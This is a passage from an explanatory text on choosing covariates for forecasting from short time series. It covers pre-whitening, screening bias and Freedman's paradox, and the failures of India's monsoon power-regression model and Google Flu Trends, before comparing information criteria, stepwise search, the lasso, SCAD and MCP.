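A third remedy, pre-whitening, removes the persistence from each covariate before selection. This should help because, as the table shows, the effective sample size is the full 40 if either a or b is zero. Granger and Newbold considered the idea in 1974. Tonini and colleagues combine pre-whitening with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They fit a small ARMA model (ARIMA without the differencing) to each candidate and keep only the residuals, the part of each value that the candidate's own past did not predict. They then run the lasso on these residuals and lags of the target.

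In one case this loses nothing. Suppose y = βx + ε in every year, and both x and ε equal φ times their previous value plus new shocks u and ω. Substituting for x and ε gives

$$y_t = \beta u_t + \varphi y_{t-1} + \omega_t$$

The coefficient on the shock u is the original β, and the lagged target accounts for all the persistence. If x and ε persist to different degrees, the equation holds only approximately.

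In simulations with 150 observations and 75 candidates, 10 of them relevant, the ordinary lasso kept 30% of the irrelevant candidates when each series had a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value. Pre-whitening reduced this to 3% and lowered the root mean squared forecast error by 30%. When the correlation was only 0.3, it lowered the error by 3%. The signal in these simulations had ten times the variance of the noise, which is far more favourable than in most forecasting problems.

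Tonini and colleagues also forecast euro-area inflation from 309 monthly series, using 120 months of data at a time. For forecasts 12 months ahead, the ordinary lasso kept 66 variables on average, and its mean squared error was 93% higher than that of a benchmark model using only past inflation. Three other versions of the lasso were also less accurate than the benchmark. With pre-whitening, the lasso kept about six variables, most of them consumer prices. Its mean squared error was 10% below the benchmark's at 12 months, a difference that could be due to chance, and 21% below at 24 months, where the difference was statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the ordinary lasso therefore came from removing the error that the covariates had added. The test used a single vintage of revised data, so the gain in real time could be smaller. A planner with 40 observations would have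 to estimate each pre-whitening filter from a third as much data.

### Relationships that change over time

A candidate can pass every check and later stop predicting well. Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that prices, exchange rates and output reliably predicted tourist arrivals in Australia until the third quarter of 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but not afterwards.

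Irrelevant covariates are also a risk when conditions change. Suppose the gas price has no effect on consumption, but its estimated coefficient is 0.1 by chance, with both series measured in standard deviations. In an ordinary year, the resulting error is small. If the price jumps by eight standard deviations, the forecast moves by 0.8 standard deviations even though consumption is unaffected. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* finds that, during breaks of this type, each additional irrelevant covariate makes the forecast error worse, so a forecast from the target's own past is almost always better.

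Forecasters often respond to change by giving recent observations more weight. In *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023) argue for selecting covariates on the full record with equal weights, and weighting recent data more heavily only when estimating the coefficients of the selected covariates. Over a long record, the apparent effect of a noise variable averages out toward zero, but weighting weakens this averaging. If each year counts 10% less than the one after it, 40 years contain about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones, and chance correlations become larger.

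In forecasts of returns on 28 American stocks and of economic growth in 33 countries, weighting the data at the selection stage made the results worse. The supporting theory applies as the record grows without limit, so it guarantees little for 40 observations. The theory also defines a useful covariate by its average effect over the whole record. If a covariate raised consumption for 20 years and lowered it for the next 20, its effect could average out to zero, and the procedure would miss it. Keeping a covariate whose effect has ended is a less serious mistake, because estimation on recent data should give it a small coefficient.

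Separating the two steps also lets the planner drop old years, which was impossible with all 20 covariates. With three covariates fixed in advance, dropping the first 20 years raises the error added by estimation from 8% to 19% of the noise variance, which may be worthwhile if the old relationship no longer holds. If the planner found the three by searching, the added error will be larger.

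## Screening candidates by past correlation, and two forecasting systems it misled

Many forecasters screen candidate covariates by calculating each one's correlation with the target over past years and keeping those with the highest. Screening does limited harm with a handful of candidates, but with hundreds, most of the correlations it finds may be noise.

Suppose a forecaster tests 100 independent covariates that have no signal, at the usual 5% significance level. Five should pass by chance. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and even with 20 candidates it is 64%. *Pitfalls of Statistical Prediction* (DelSole, 2010) quotes the rule behind this calculation from a 1914 paper by Gilbert Walker, who was then in charge of India's monsoon forecasts.

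Screening also changes what counts as a high correlation. In *Pitfalls of statistical forecasting*, Tippett simulated 30-year sets of forecasts with no skill. A single set had a correlation above 0.3 with the outcomes about 5% of the time, but the best of ten sets did so 42% of the time.

### Freedman's paradox

Many analysts then fit a new regression on the covariates that passed. The statistician David Freedman showed in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983) how misleading this new regression can be. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, took one column as the target and regressed it on the other 50. R² was 0.50, about what 50 noise covariates should give. One coefficient passed a significance test at the 5% level, and 15 passed at the more lenient 25% level.

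Freedman then dropped the other 35 covariates and fitted the 15 to the same 100 rows. R² fell to 0.36, but six of the 15 coefficients were now significant at the 5% level. The p-value of the whole regression, which is the chance of a fit at least this good if no covariate has any signal, fell from 0.53 to 0.0005. An analyst who saw only the second regression would have concluded that the covariates mattered.

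Freedman ran the simulation ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times and got much the same result. Dropping the weak covariates lowered the average R² from 0.50 to 0.31 and the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.011. About 12 or 13 covariates should survive a 25% test. If the analyst had picked that many at random, R² would have averaged about 0.13, so more than half of the 0.31 comes from using the test to select them. The test in the second regression adjusts for the number of surviving covariates but not for the ones the analyst tried and dropped.

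Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated the exercise at the planner's scale, with 40 observations and 20 noise covariates. They used stepwise selection, which automatically adds and removes covariates according to their significance. The 95% confidence intervals for the covariates it kept contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time.

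Screening can also exaggerate the effects of real but weak covariates. In another simulation, Lukacs and colleagues gave one covariate a true coefficient of 0.05 and added seven covariates of pure noise. When stepwise selection kept the weak covariate, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168. With 40 observations, an effect that small can hardly pass a test unless noise inflates the estimate, so screening tends to keep the covariate only in samples where the estimate is too large. A forecast that uses the estimate reacts too strongly to the covariate.

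### Why cross-validation after screening misses the fault

A careful forecaster would check the screened model on data not used to fit it. Cross-validation is a common way to do this with a short series. In its leave-one-out form, the forecaster removes one year, fits the model to the others, forecasts the missing year, and repeats this for every year.

DelSole tested whether this check exposes a useless covariate. The experiment, which belongs to work that DelSole and Jagadish Shukla published in 2009 as *Artificial Skill due to Predictor Screening*, compared 200 series of random numbers with India's monsoon rainfall. The best of the 200 had a correlation of 0.38 with rainfall. DelSole then cross-validated a model using that series over 57 years, and it still appeared to have skill. The fault arises as follows:

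1. The forecaster calculates all 200 correlations from the full record and keeps the highest. That series came first partly because it happened to be low in the drought years.
2. The forecaster leaves out one drought year and refits the coefficient. One year in 57 makes little difference, so the coefficient stays close to its old value.
3. The forecaster multiplies the coefficient by the series' low value for the missing year, and correctly forecasts low rainfall.
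4. The same happens for most other years, because every one of them helped to decide which series the forecaster kept.

A correlation of 0.38 lowers the in-sample squared error to 1 − 0.38², or 86% of the variance of rainfall. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each year's error equals its fitted error divided by one minus its leverage. With two fitted numbers and 57 years, leverage averages 2/57, which raises the squared error by only about 7%. The model then appears to beat the historical average, cross-validated in the same way, by about 11%. But its true coefficient is zero, so in new years its forecasts add noise, and their expected squared error is about 14% higher than that of the historical average.

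The more candidates and combinations a search covers, the better its results tend to look. DelSole correlated rainfall with sea temperatures around the world and turned the resulting maps for two seasons into two covariates. The regression had an R² of 0.74 for 1950–1989 and also did well under cross-validation, but its forecasts for 1990–2006 had a correlation of −0.12 with actual rainfall. Tippett described a procedure that screened the 40 members of a climate model's ensemble, combined the best ones and then screened the combinations. Its cross-validated correlation was 0.84. When Tippett applied the same procedure to random numbers 1,000 times, the average cross-validated correlation was 0.8.

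Cross-validation works here only if the forecaster repeats the screening each time a year is left out, without using that year. Few people can do that for covariates taken from earlier research, because the earlier researchers had already seen the data from all the years.

### The Indian monsoon model

The India Meteorological Department has issued monsoon forecasts since 1886. In 1988 it adopted a new model for the June–September rainfall of the whole country, and its forecasts drew wide attention from government and the stock market. Gowariker, Thapliyal and colleagues (1989), in *Parametric and power regression models*, described the first version, which had 15 covariates. A sixteenth soon followed. The covariates included Himalayan snow cover, sea temperatures off Peru and air pressure in Argentina. The model was a "power regression", whose basic form is

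$$R = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{16} C_i\,X_i^{\,k_i}$$

R is the season's rainfall and the X's are the covariates. For each covariate, the developers fitted a coefficient Cᵢ and a power kᵢ, which allowed the relationship to be curved. With the constant, 16 covariates require 33 fitted quantities, not counting any used to rescale the covariates.

The 1989 version had 31 such quantities, which its developers fitted to the 23 years from 1958 to 1980. Least squares can't estimate 31 numbers from 23 observations at once, so the developers found the best power for each covariate separately and then combined the results. Even without the powers, 15 covariates of pure noise would give an average R² of 0.68 over 23 years. If the covariates did contain signal and the developers had fixed them in advance, the formula for the out-of-sample error would give 3.1σ².

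Gowariker and colleagues tested the model on later years, 1981–1988, and found the results encouraging. But according to *Flaws in a forecast model* (2000), an article in the Indian news magazine Frontline, the department chose its covariates using data for 1951–1987. If so, seven of the eight test years had already influenced that choice, and the test had the same flaw as cross-validation after screening.

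The developers considered the number of covariates a strength. In *A Power Regression Model for Long Range Forecast of Southwest Monsoon Rainfall* (1991), Gowariker, Thapliyal and colleagues argued that forecasts from one to four covariates could not be reliable every year, because many regional and global conditions shape the monsoon together. They added that the forecasts for 1988 to 1990 had been correct. *A Parsimonious model for prediction of monsoon rainfall in India* (1991) reported that five of the original 15 covariates were usually enough to assess the probability of normal rainfall.

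#### The forecasts and the outcomes

The department gave the model an error margin of 4 percentage points. *Weathering the drought*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, lists the forecasts and outcomes for 1994 to 2001 as percentages of the long-term average. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, compare the model's errors with the errors from forecasting 100% every year.

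| Year | Forecast | Actual | Model's miss | Miss of a constant 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 92 | 110 | 18 | 10 |
| 1995 | 97 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| 1996 | 96 | 103 | 7 | 3 |
| 1997 | 92 | 102 | 10 | 2 |
| 1998 | 99 | 105 | 6 | 5 |
| 1999 | 108 | 96 | 12 | 4 |
| 2000 | 99 | 92 | 7 | 8 |
| 2001 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 9 |

The model was within its margin in one of the eight years, and the constant forecast was in four. The model's mean squared error was about 2.5 times the constant forecast's, an out-of-sample R² of −1.5. Without 1994, the worst year, the ratio is still 2.2.

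The model did better in the earlier years. In 1988 the department correctly forecast a wet season, and rainfall was 19% above normal. Frontline counted six forecasts that missed by more than the margin in the 11 years before 2000. Five of those are in the table, so only one was in 1989–1993. For 1988–2001, Frontline counted nine misses and Down To Earth counted ten.

Rajeevan (2001), in *Prediction of Indian summer monsoon*, gave the department's own figure for its root mean squared forecast error in 1988–2000 as 7.6%. That is below the long-run standard deviation of rainfall, about 10%, but rainfall varied less than usual in most of these years. The error is nearly twice the stated margin of 4%, and overfitting alone could explain the difference. With 16 covariates and 31 years of data, the expected squared error is 4.4 times as large out of sample as in sample. If the 4% was the typical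 error over the fitting years, the expected forecast error would be about 8.4%, without allowing for screening or the fitted powers.

Yet the department could claim an unbroken run of correct forecasts, because it judged them mainly by category. It forecast "normal" rainfall, meaning within 10% of the average, for every season from 1989 to 2001, and was right each time. P. K. Das, a former head of the department, told Frontline that rainfall is in this range about 70% of the time. J. Srinivasan of the Indian Institute of Science said that a forecast of normal or above-normal rainfall would be right 90% of the time, however good or bad the model.

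#### The revision of 2000 and the drought of 2002

In 2000 the department replaced four covariates whose correlation with rainfall had weakened. *Updated operational models for long-range forecasts of Indian summer monsoon rainfall* reports that the revised model had an average error of 3.2% for 1991–1999, compared with 7.0% for the forecasts the department had issued. But the department had refitted the model to 1971–1995, so five of the nine test years were in the fitting data. Rajeevan gives correlations for the new covariates over 1958–1999, which suggests that the department also used the other four years to choose them. The fitting record was also shorter than before, with 25 years for 16 covariates.

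The revised model's forecast errors exceeded its margin of error in 2000 and 2001. For 2002, the department again forecast a normal monsoon. Rainfall was 49% below normal in July and 19% below normal for the season, and drought affected 312 of India's 523 districts.

The government defended the model in *Prediction of Monsoons* (2002), a minister's reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The minister said that the model had correctly predicted normal rainfall for 14 years and that any statistical model is likely to fail occasionally. The minister added that the leading global centres, which used physical climate models, had not foreseen the drought either. This is a fair point about 2002, since overfitting can't be blamed for missing a drought that hardly any method predicted. The model's repeated misses since 1994 are better evidence against it.

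#### Overfitting or a changing climate?

Critics had raised the problem well before the drought. In *Seasonal Forecasting of Indian Summer Monsoon Rainfall*, Krishna Kumar, Soman and Rupa Kumar wrote that a model with 16 covariates and 31 years of data was overfitted, and that many of the covariates duplicated one another. They also questioned the model's use of powers, because researchers had found the covariates by looking for linear correlations. Das made similar criticisms in *Frontline* and complained that the department had not explained how it screened the candidates.

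The department's scientists blamed changes in the climate. V. Thapliyal, one of the model's developers, argued that correlations with rainfall rise and fall over the decades, and that a large group of covariates is safer than a small one because some will still predict rainfall. This argument would be stronger if the model had averaged the covariates' signals, but it estimated a separate coefficient and power for each one, which adds error with every covariate.

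Rajeevan supported the department's explanation with a smaller model of five covariates, fitted to 1901–2000. Its forecasts tracked rainfall well from the 1960s to the 1990s but poorly in the 1930s and 1940s and in the most recent years. Either a real change in the climate or screening could produce this pattern. Researchers had found many of the known covariates from their correlations with rainfall in roughly 1950 to 1985, and covariates chosen because of chance correlations fit best in the years used to choose them and worse before and after.

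One covariate does suggest that a relationship with rainfall really changed. The position in April of a ridge of high pressure about 6 km above India had a correlation of 0.71 with rainfall from 1939 to 1984. In 46 independent years, a correlation that high would arise by chance less than once in a million tries, so only an enormous search would be likely to find one by accident. By 2001, according to Rajeevan, the correlation had become slightly negative. The measurement may be partly at fault, because locating the ridge requires subjective judgement, as Krishna Kumar and colleagues note. The department's forecasts probably suffered from both chance correlations and real changes, and it was hard to distinguish the two in a model with 33 fitted quantities.

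#### What replaced the model

*IMD's new operational models for long-range forecast of southwest monsoon rainfall* (Rajeevan, Pai and colleagues, 2004) describes the models that the India Meteorological Department introduced in 2003. The department kept the power regression but reduced the covariates to eight for the April forecast and ten for the July update (India Meteorological Department, 2003). Eight covariates still require 17 fitted quantities. The forecasts for 2003 were accurate, but in 2004 the department forecast average rainfall and India had another drought.

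DelSole compared the covariates behind the department's May 2006 forecast with the best six of 200 random series. The two sets did about equally well in cross-validation over 1981–2004. The department's issued forecasts for 1999–2007 had a correlation of −0.42 with actual rainfall. Nine years are too few to prove that the forecasts were worse than no forecast, but the results give no evidence of skill.

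The department now combines a statistical system with an ensemble of global climate models, which simulate the atmosphere and oceans, so they depend much less on correlations in a short rainfall record. The Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Parliament Question* (2025) lists forecasts for 2021 to 2025 that were all within 3 percentage points of the actual rainfall. Their mean squared error was about a tenth of that from forecasting 100% of the average every year. The old model's error in 1994–2001 was 2.5 times that of the same constant forecast. Five years is a short trial, however, and physical models have failed too. The Hindu reported that rainfall in 2019 was 110% of the average, after a climate model had forecast 94% in April and 99% in August.

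### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, had a much larger pool of candidates. It estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this share with a delay of one to two weeks, whereas Google could count searches within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explained how Google built Flu Trends in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They compared each of the 50 million most common search terms in the United States with the CDC's flu figures for nine regions over 128 weeks, or 1,152 data points. They ranked the terms by their average correlation across the regions, which favoured terms that followed regional differences in flu. They then added up the searches for the top term, the top two and so on, and checked how well each total matched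 data left out of the fit. The total for the top 45 terms matched best.

The final equation was very simple:

$$\mathrm{logit}(I) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used one of the 45 terms, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The model had two coefficients and 1,152 data points, so the error from estimating the coefficients was negligible, and any overfitting had to come from the choice of terms.

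All 45 terms appeared to concern flu or related illnesses, but terms further down the list included "high school basketball", which Americans search for in winter. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) considered this a warning that the method had overfitted a small number of cases.

The effective sample size was far smaller than 1,152, because flu rises and falls over many weeks and does so in all nine regions each winter. If the 1,152 data points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with flu. With an effective sample size of 20, the best would reach about 0.9. The data covered only a few winters, so any term that peaked in winter could match them.

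A test on new data did not reveal the problem. Google had not used data from the 2007–2008 season to fit the model, and the model's estimates for that season had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But the season was another ordinary winter, when a search term that tracks winter predicts flu nearly as well as one that tracks flu.

#### The misses of 2009 and 2013

Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which reached the United States in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic*, found that its correlation with the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 during this wave. Lazer and colleagues described the original model as part flu detector and part winter detector. People may also search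 differently during a summer pandemic, so screening may not fully explain the error. Google chose a new, larger set of search terms later in 2009.

The new version's estimates were too high instead. In early 2013, the journal Nature reported that the system's estimate for the winter peak was about double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

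They also compared Google Flu Trends with forecasts based only on CDC figures that had already been published. Even three-week-old figures gave better estimates of current flu than Google did. In their test, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.31 for a model based on the CDC's past figures. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tried an even simpler benchmark, which repeated the most recent official figure. Its average error over 2007–2015 was 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google.

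#### Changes in the search service

Overfitting explains the overestimates of 2011–2013 less well than it explains the error in 2009. Noise in the choice of search terms should cause errors in both directions, but nearly all of these were overestimates. The relationship between searches and illness had probably changed.

Google attributed its 2012–2013 overestimate to heavy news coverage of flu, which led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause, because the estimates had also been too high the winter before and the model had handled earlier flu scares. They pointed to changes in Google's search service, which began suggesting additional search terms in 2011 and, in early 2012, began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both features could lead the same number of sick people to make more flu-related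 searches. The evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders could not see Google's search records or the full list of terms.

A better choice of terms in 2009 would not have protected the model from a change to the search page in 2011, but frequent refitting would have helped, as would comparing its estimates with each new CDC figure. The errors were easy to predict, because an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next.

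#### Later models that used searches

Searches contained information that the CDC's past figures lacked. When Lazer and colleagues combined the two sources, the average error fell to 0.23 points, about a quarter lower than with the CDC figures alone. Google also began to include official data in its American model in 2014. It stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model from the previous 52 weeks of official figures and 100 search terms, and refitted it every week to the latest two years of data. This gave them 152 candidates for 104 observations, so they used the lasso to choose among them. Over several flu seasons, including the 2009 pandemic, the model was more accurate than both Google Flu Trends and a forecast that repeated the latest official figure.

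## Selecting a few covariates: information criteria, stepwise search, the lasso and multiple testing

A planner who wants a small model needs a rule for when to include another covariate. In-sample error can't be the rule, because it falls with every added covariate. An information criterion corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the number of estimated parameters. The planner calculates the criterion for each model over the same years and chooses the model with the lowest value.

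### Information criteria

For a regression with Gaussian noise, the common criteria are, apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k$$

$$\mathrm{AICc} = \mathrm{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

RSS is the sum of squared in-sample errors, and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the constant and the noise variance. A model with p covariates therefore has k = p + 2.

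The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to select models that forecast accurately. In the large-sample approximation, fitting p covariates lowers the in-sample error to σ²(1 − p/n) and raises the out-of-sample error to σ²(1 + p/n). On the logarithmic scale of the criteria, this gap is about 2p, which is the penalty AIC adds for p covariates. AICc has the same purpose but includes a correction for small samples.

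If one of the candidate models is true, BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, will select it given enough data. *Selecting predictors* recommends AICc, AIC or cross-validation for forecasting instead, because a true model rarely exists, and even a true model may not forecast best, since the forecaster still has to estimate its coefficients.

Suppose that only 30 of the planner's years are usable. The penalties for a model with two covariates (k = 4) and one with ten (k = 12) are:

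| Estimated parameters (k) | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| 12 | 24 | 42.4 | 40.8 |

AIC favors adding the eight extra covariates only if they reduce the squared in-sample error by at least 41%. The threshold is 60% for BIC and 66% for AICc. Eight useless covariates would reduce the error by 30% on average, but sometimes by much more. They would reach the AIC threshold in about 17% of samples, the BIC threshold in about 1% and the AICc threshold in about 0.3%.

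The AICc penalty equals the AIC penalty multiplied by n/(n − k − 1). This factor is close to 1 with hundreds of observations and a few parameters, but it matters a great deal in a short series with many covariates, because AIC becomes unreliable as p approaches n. The in-sample error then falls toward zero, and its logarithm falls without limit, while the AIC penalty rises by only 2 per parameter. With 40 observations, a model with 35 useless covariates has an AIC about 31 points lower, on average, than a model with none. The AICc penalty for the 35-covariate model is 1,480.

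The criteria work well when the forecaster compares a few models chosen in advance. In its simulation with unrelated series, freerangestats.info first compared two ARIMA models, one without covariates and one with the two useless covariates, unlagged. The covariates improved the fit by 0.4 points, but AIC rose by 3.6, AICc by 4.0 and BIC by 9.0, so all three correctly favoured the model without them.

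None of the formulas includes the number of models compared. Twenty candidate covariates can form 1,048,576 subsets, but a three-covariate model gets the same penalty whether it was the only model considered or the best of a million. Suppose there are 40 years of data and all 20 candidates are useless and unrelated to one another. The chance that at least one of the 20 single-covariate models scores better than the model with no covariates is about 98% under AIC, 95% under AICc and 73% under BIC. Lecture slides from IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, warn that every common selection method, including AIC and BIC, can give misleading results after screening.

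### Stepwise search

Comparing a million subsets takes time, and with 50 candidates it is hardly possible. Stepwise search tries only a small share of them. The textbook chapter *Model selection* describes it as a greedy search, meaning that each step makes the best immediate improvement. A typical version works as follows:

1. Start with a model that has no covariates.
2. Add each remaining candidate in turn, and calculate the criterion for each resulting model.
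3. Keep the addition that lowers the criterion most.
4. Check whether dropping any covariate already in the model would lower the criterion further, and if so drop it.
5. Repeat until no single addition or removal lowers the criterion.

A search that only adds covariates requires about 210 regressions for 20 candidates. A backward search starts with all the candidates and removes them one at a time, so least squares can't fit its first model if there are more candidates than observations. MathWorks warns in its MATLAB documentation that different starting models can lead to different results. The final model is better than any model one step away, but a model more than one step away may be better still.

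A forward search can miss covariates that are useful only together. Suppose that consumption depends on the gap between the prices of gas and oil, because some factories switch between the two fuels. If the two prices have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, each price alone accounts for only 2.5% of the variance of the gap. The search would probably add neither, although together they determine the gap exactly.

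More often, the search includes irrelevant terms. In the freerangestats.info example, a backward search started with 62 candidate terms and 89 usable observations. Twenty of the terms were lags of the target, which contained real signal, and the other 42 came from the two unrelated series. The final model kept 13 terms, eight of them from the unrelated series. Testing each of the 42 useless terms once at the 5% level would let through about two on average.

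The search used a penalty of 4.7 per parameter, slightly stricter than BIC. But when a model has 62 terms and only 89 observations, dropping any term raises the in-sample error by a large proportion, so at the start the penalty could remove only terms with t-values below about 1.2. The cut-off rose to about 2 as the model shrank, but by then the remaining terms were jointly fitting noise.

The stepwise model had an R² of 0.76, and every covariate passed a significance test, so an analyst might have concluded that one series affected the target after 16 periods and the other after 17. Yet the model forecast nearly the same false decline as the full model with all 62 terms. In the same post, a lasso fitted to the 62 terms set nearly all the coefficients of the unrelated series to zero and kept the first two lags of the target. Its forecasts were similar to those of the ARIMA model without covariates.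 The post did not measure forecast errors.

### The lasso

The lasso chooses covariates and shrinks their coefficients in one calculation. After scaling the covariates to the same variance, it finds the coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(y_t-b_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_jx_{jt}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|b_j|$$

The lasso minimizes the least-squares criterion plus a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients. The forecaster sets the strength of the penalty, λ. When λ is zero, the result is least squares, and when λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero.

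The effect is easiest to see when the covariates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Moving a coefficient from its least-squares value b̂ to b then adds n(b − b̂)² to the squared error, and saves λ for each unit by which the coefficient shrinks. The best compromise is to move every coefficient toward zero by λ/(2n), and to stop at zero:

$$b^{\text{lasso}} = \mathrm{sign}(\hat b)\,\max\!\left(|\hat b|-\frac{\lambda}{2n},\,0\right)$$

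Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With 40 observations and λ = 16, the threshold is 0.2, so least-squares coefficients of 0.6, 0.25 and −0.1 become 0.4, 0.05 and 0.

Whether the lasso forecasts better than least squares here depends on which true coefficients are nonzero. If the true values are 0.6, 0 and 0, errors in the least-squares coefficients add 0.25² + 0.1², or about 0.07, to the expected squared forecast error, while errors in the lasso coefficients add 0.2² + 0.05², or about 0.04. But if the true value of the second coefficient is 0.25, least squares adds 0.01 and the lasso adds 0.08.

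The lasso's shrinkage also offsets the overfitting that comes from searching over covariates. At a fixed penalty, its degrees of freedom equal the number of covariates it keeps on average, whereas best-subset search can have many more degrees of freedom than covariates kept. A useless covariate that barely gets into the lasso model has a coefficient near zero, so it does little harm to the forecast.

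#### Choosing the penalty

Forecasters usually choose the lasso penalty, λ, by cross-validation. They divide the observations into, say, ten groups, fit the lasso to nine at many penalties, and measure the errors on the tenth. After repeating this for each group, they choose the penalty with the lowest average error. A stricter alternative, the one-standard-error rule, is to choose the largest penalty whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest.

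Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, point out that standard software assigns observations to the groups at random. That suits independent observations but not time series, whose neighbouring values resemble each other. Pesaran and Smith kept the observations in time order. Because the variance of inflation differed between periods, they chose a penalty for each group and averaged the ten.

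The rule used to choose the lasso's penalty can greatly change which covariates it selects. Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri (2026), in *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing*, ran simulations with 100 to 300 observations and 100 to 300 candidate covariates, of which four mattered. With the lowest-error penalty, the lasso selected exactly those four less than 1% of the time in the median simulation design. With the one-standard-error rule, it did so 37% of the time. A penalty large enough to remove all the noise covariates also shrinks the real coefficients a lot, so the penalty that forecasts best usually leaves some noise covariates in the model.

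#### Correlated covariates

If two covariates are nearly identical, such as two gas price series, the lasso may keep only the one that happens to fit slightly better. One more year of data can reverse the choice, though the forecast may hardly change.

Correlation can also make the lasso keep a useless covariate however long the record is. Suppose consumption depends equally on industrial output and population, which are uncorrelated, and that GDP has a correlation of 0.6 with each but no effect of its own. One unit of coefficient on GDP can replace 0.6 units on output and 0.6 on population. The lasso penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which this replacement reduces from 1.2 to 1, so it includes GDP. Pesaran and Smith give the general condition for two relevant covariates whose coefficients have the same sign. The lasso can reliably exclude a useless covariate only if its correlations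 with the two add up to less than 1 plus the correlation between them. Here the sum is 1.2 and the limit is 1. The planner cannot check the condition, because that requires knowing which covariates are relevant.

#### Reducing the shrinkage

Two variants are meant to shrink the real coefficients less. The post-lasso refits the chosen covariates by least squares. In the example above, this restores 0.6 but also 0.25, which may be noise. The adaptive lasso divides the penalty on each coefficient by the size of a first estimate, so large coefficients shrink less. If the threshold is 0.05 divided by the size of the first estimate, 0.6 becomes 0.52, 0.25 becomes 0.05 and −0.1 becomes 0.

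Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, used these methods to forecast the price volatility of large American shares. The standard model is a regression on past volatility. Adding other covariates by least squares improved the forecasts only slightly or made them worse, but the covariates helped when a penalty limited the size of the coefficients. Overfitting was therefore a problem even with thousands of days of data for each share.

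### Folded concave penalties and shared trends

The lasso charges the same amount for each additional unit of a coefficient, however large the coefficient already is. Folded concave penalties start at the same rate but level off, so they leave large coefficients alone. The best known are SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) and MCP (minimax concave penalty). With uncorrelated covariates, a threshold of 0.2 and the usual settings, they change the three coefficients as follows:

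| Least squares | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Estimates with these penalties are harder to compute, because the total being minimized can have several low points and an algorithm may stop at one that isn't the lowest. In the simulations by Kapetanios and colleagues, 2,000 runs typically took about eight hours with SCAD or MCP and 13 minutes with the lasso.

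Chen, Liao and colleagues argue in *Cointegrated Regressors* (2026) that the difference matters most when covariates share trends. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a stable average but some combination of them, such as the gap between them, does return. Gas and oil prices might behave this way. To use the gap, a regression on the two prices needs a large positive coefficient on one and a large negative coefficient on the other.

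To use the gap between two prices, the lasso must give each price a coefficient, and it penalizes both. If the prices have a correlation of 0.95, the total penalty is about six times that on a single covariate with the same effect on the forecast. A longer series makes this worse, because the prices wander further while the gap stays the same size. Chen and colleagues prove that in such cases the lasso's coefficients do not approach the true ones as the series gets longer. SCAD and MCP can recover the true coefficients, because their penalties stop rising once a coefficient is large enough. In a simulation with 300 observations and 300 candidate covariates, the lasso's mean squared forecast error was at least 1.7 times that of a regression on the correct covariates, even at the best possible penalty. SCAD and MCP came close to that regression's error.

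Chen and colleagues then forecast euro-area unemployment one to three months ahead, using 10 to 20 years of monthly data at a time. They first used 38 covariates for the euro area as a whole, then 368 that included figures for individual countries. The benchmark was the most accurate of three forecasts without covariates. With the 38 covariates, the lasso beat the benchmark in eight of 18 comparisons, while SCAD and MCP beat it in all 18. For forecasts two months ahead in 2010–2025, the lasso's mean squared error was 15% above the benchmark's, and SCAD's was 29% below the benchmark's.

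The lasso kept about two covariates besides past unemployment, while the more accurate SCAD and MCP models kept about eight. This suggests that the lasso dropped real signal. However, the 18 comparisons overlap heavily. They all include 2020–2025 and cover only one target, which changes very smoothly. A planner with 40 yearly observations also has far less data to distinguish a stable gap from two trends that happened to coincide.

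### Testing one covariate at a time

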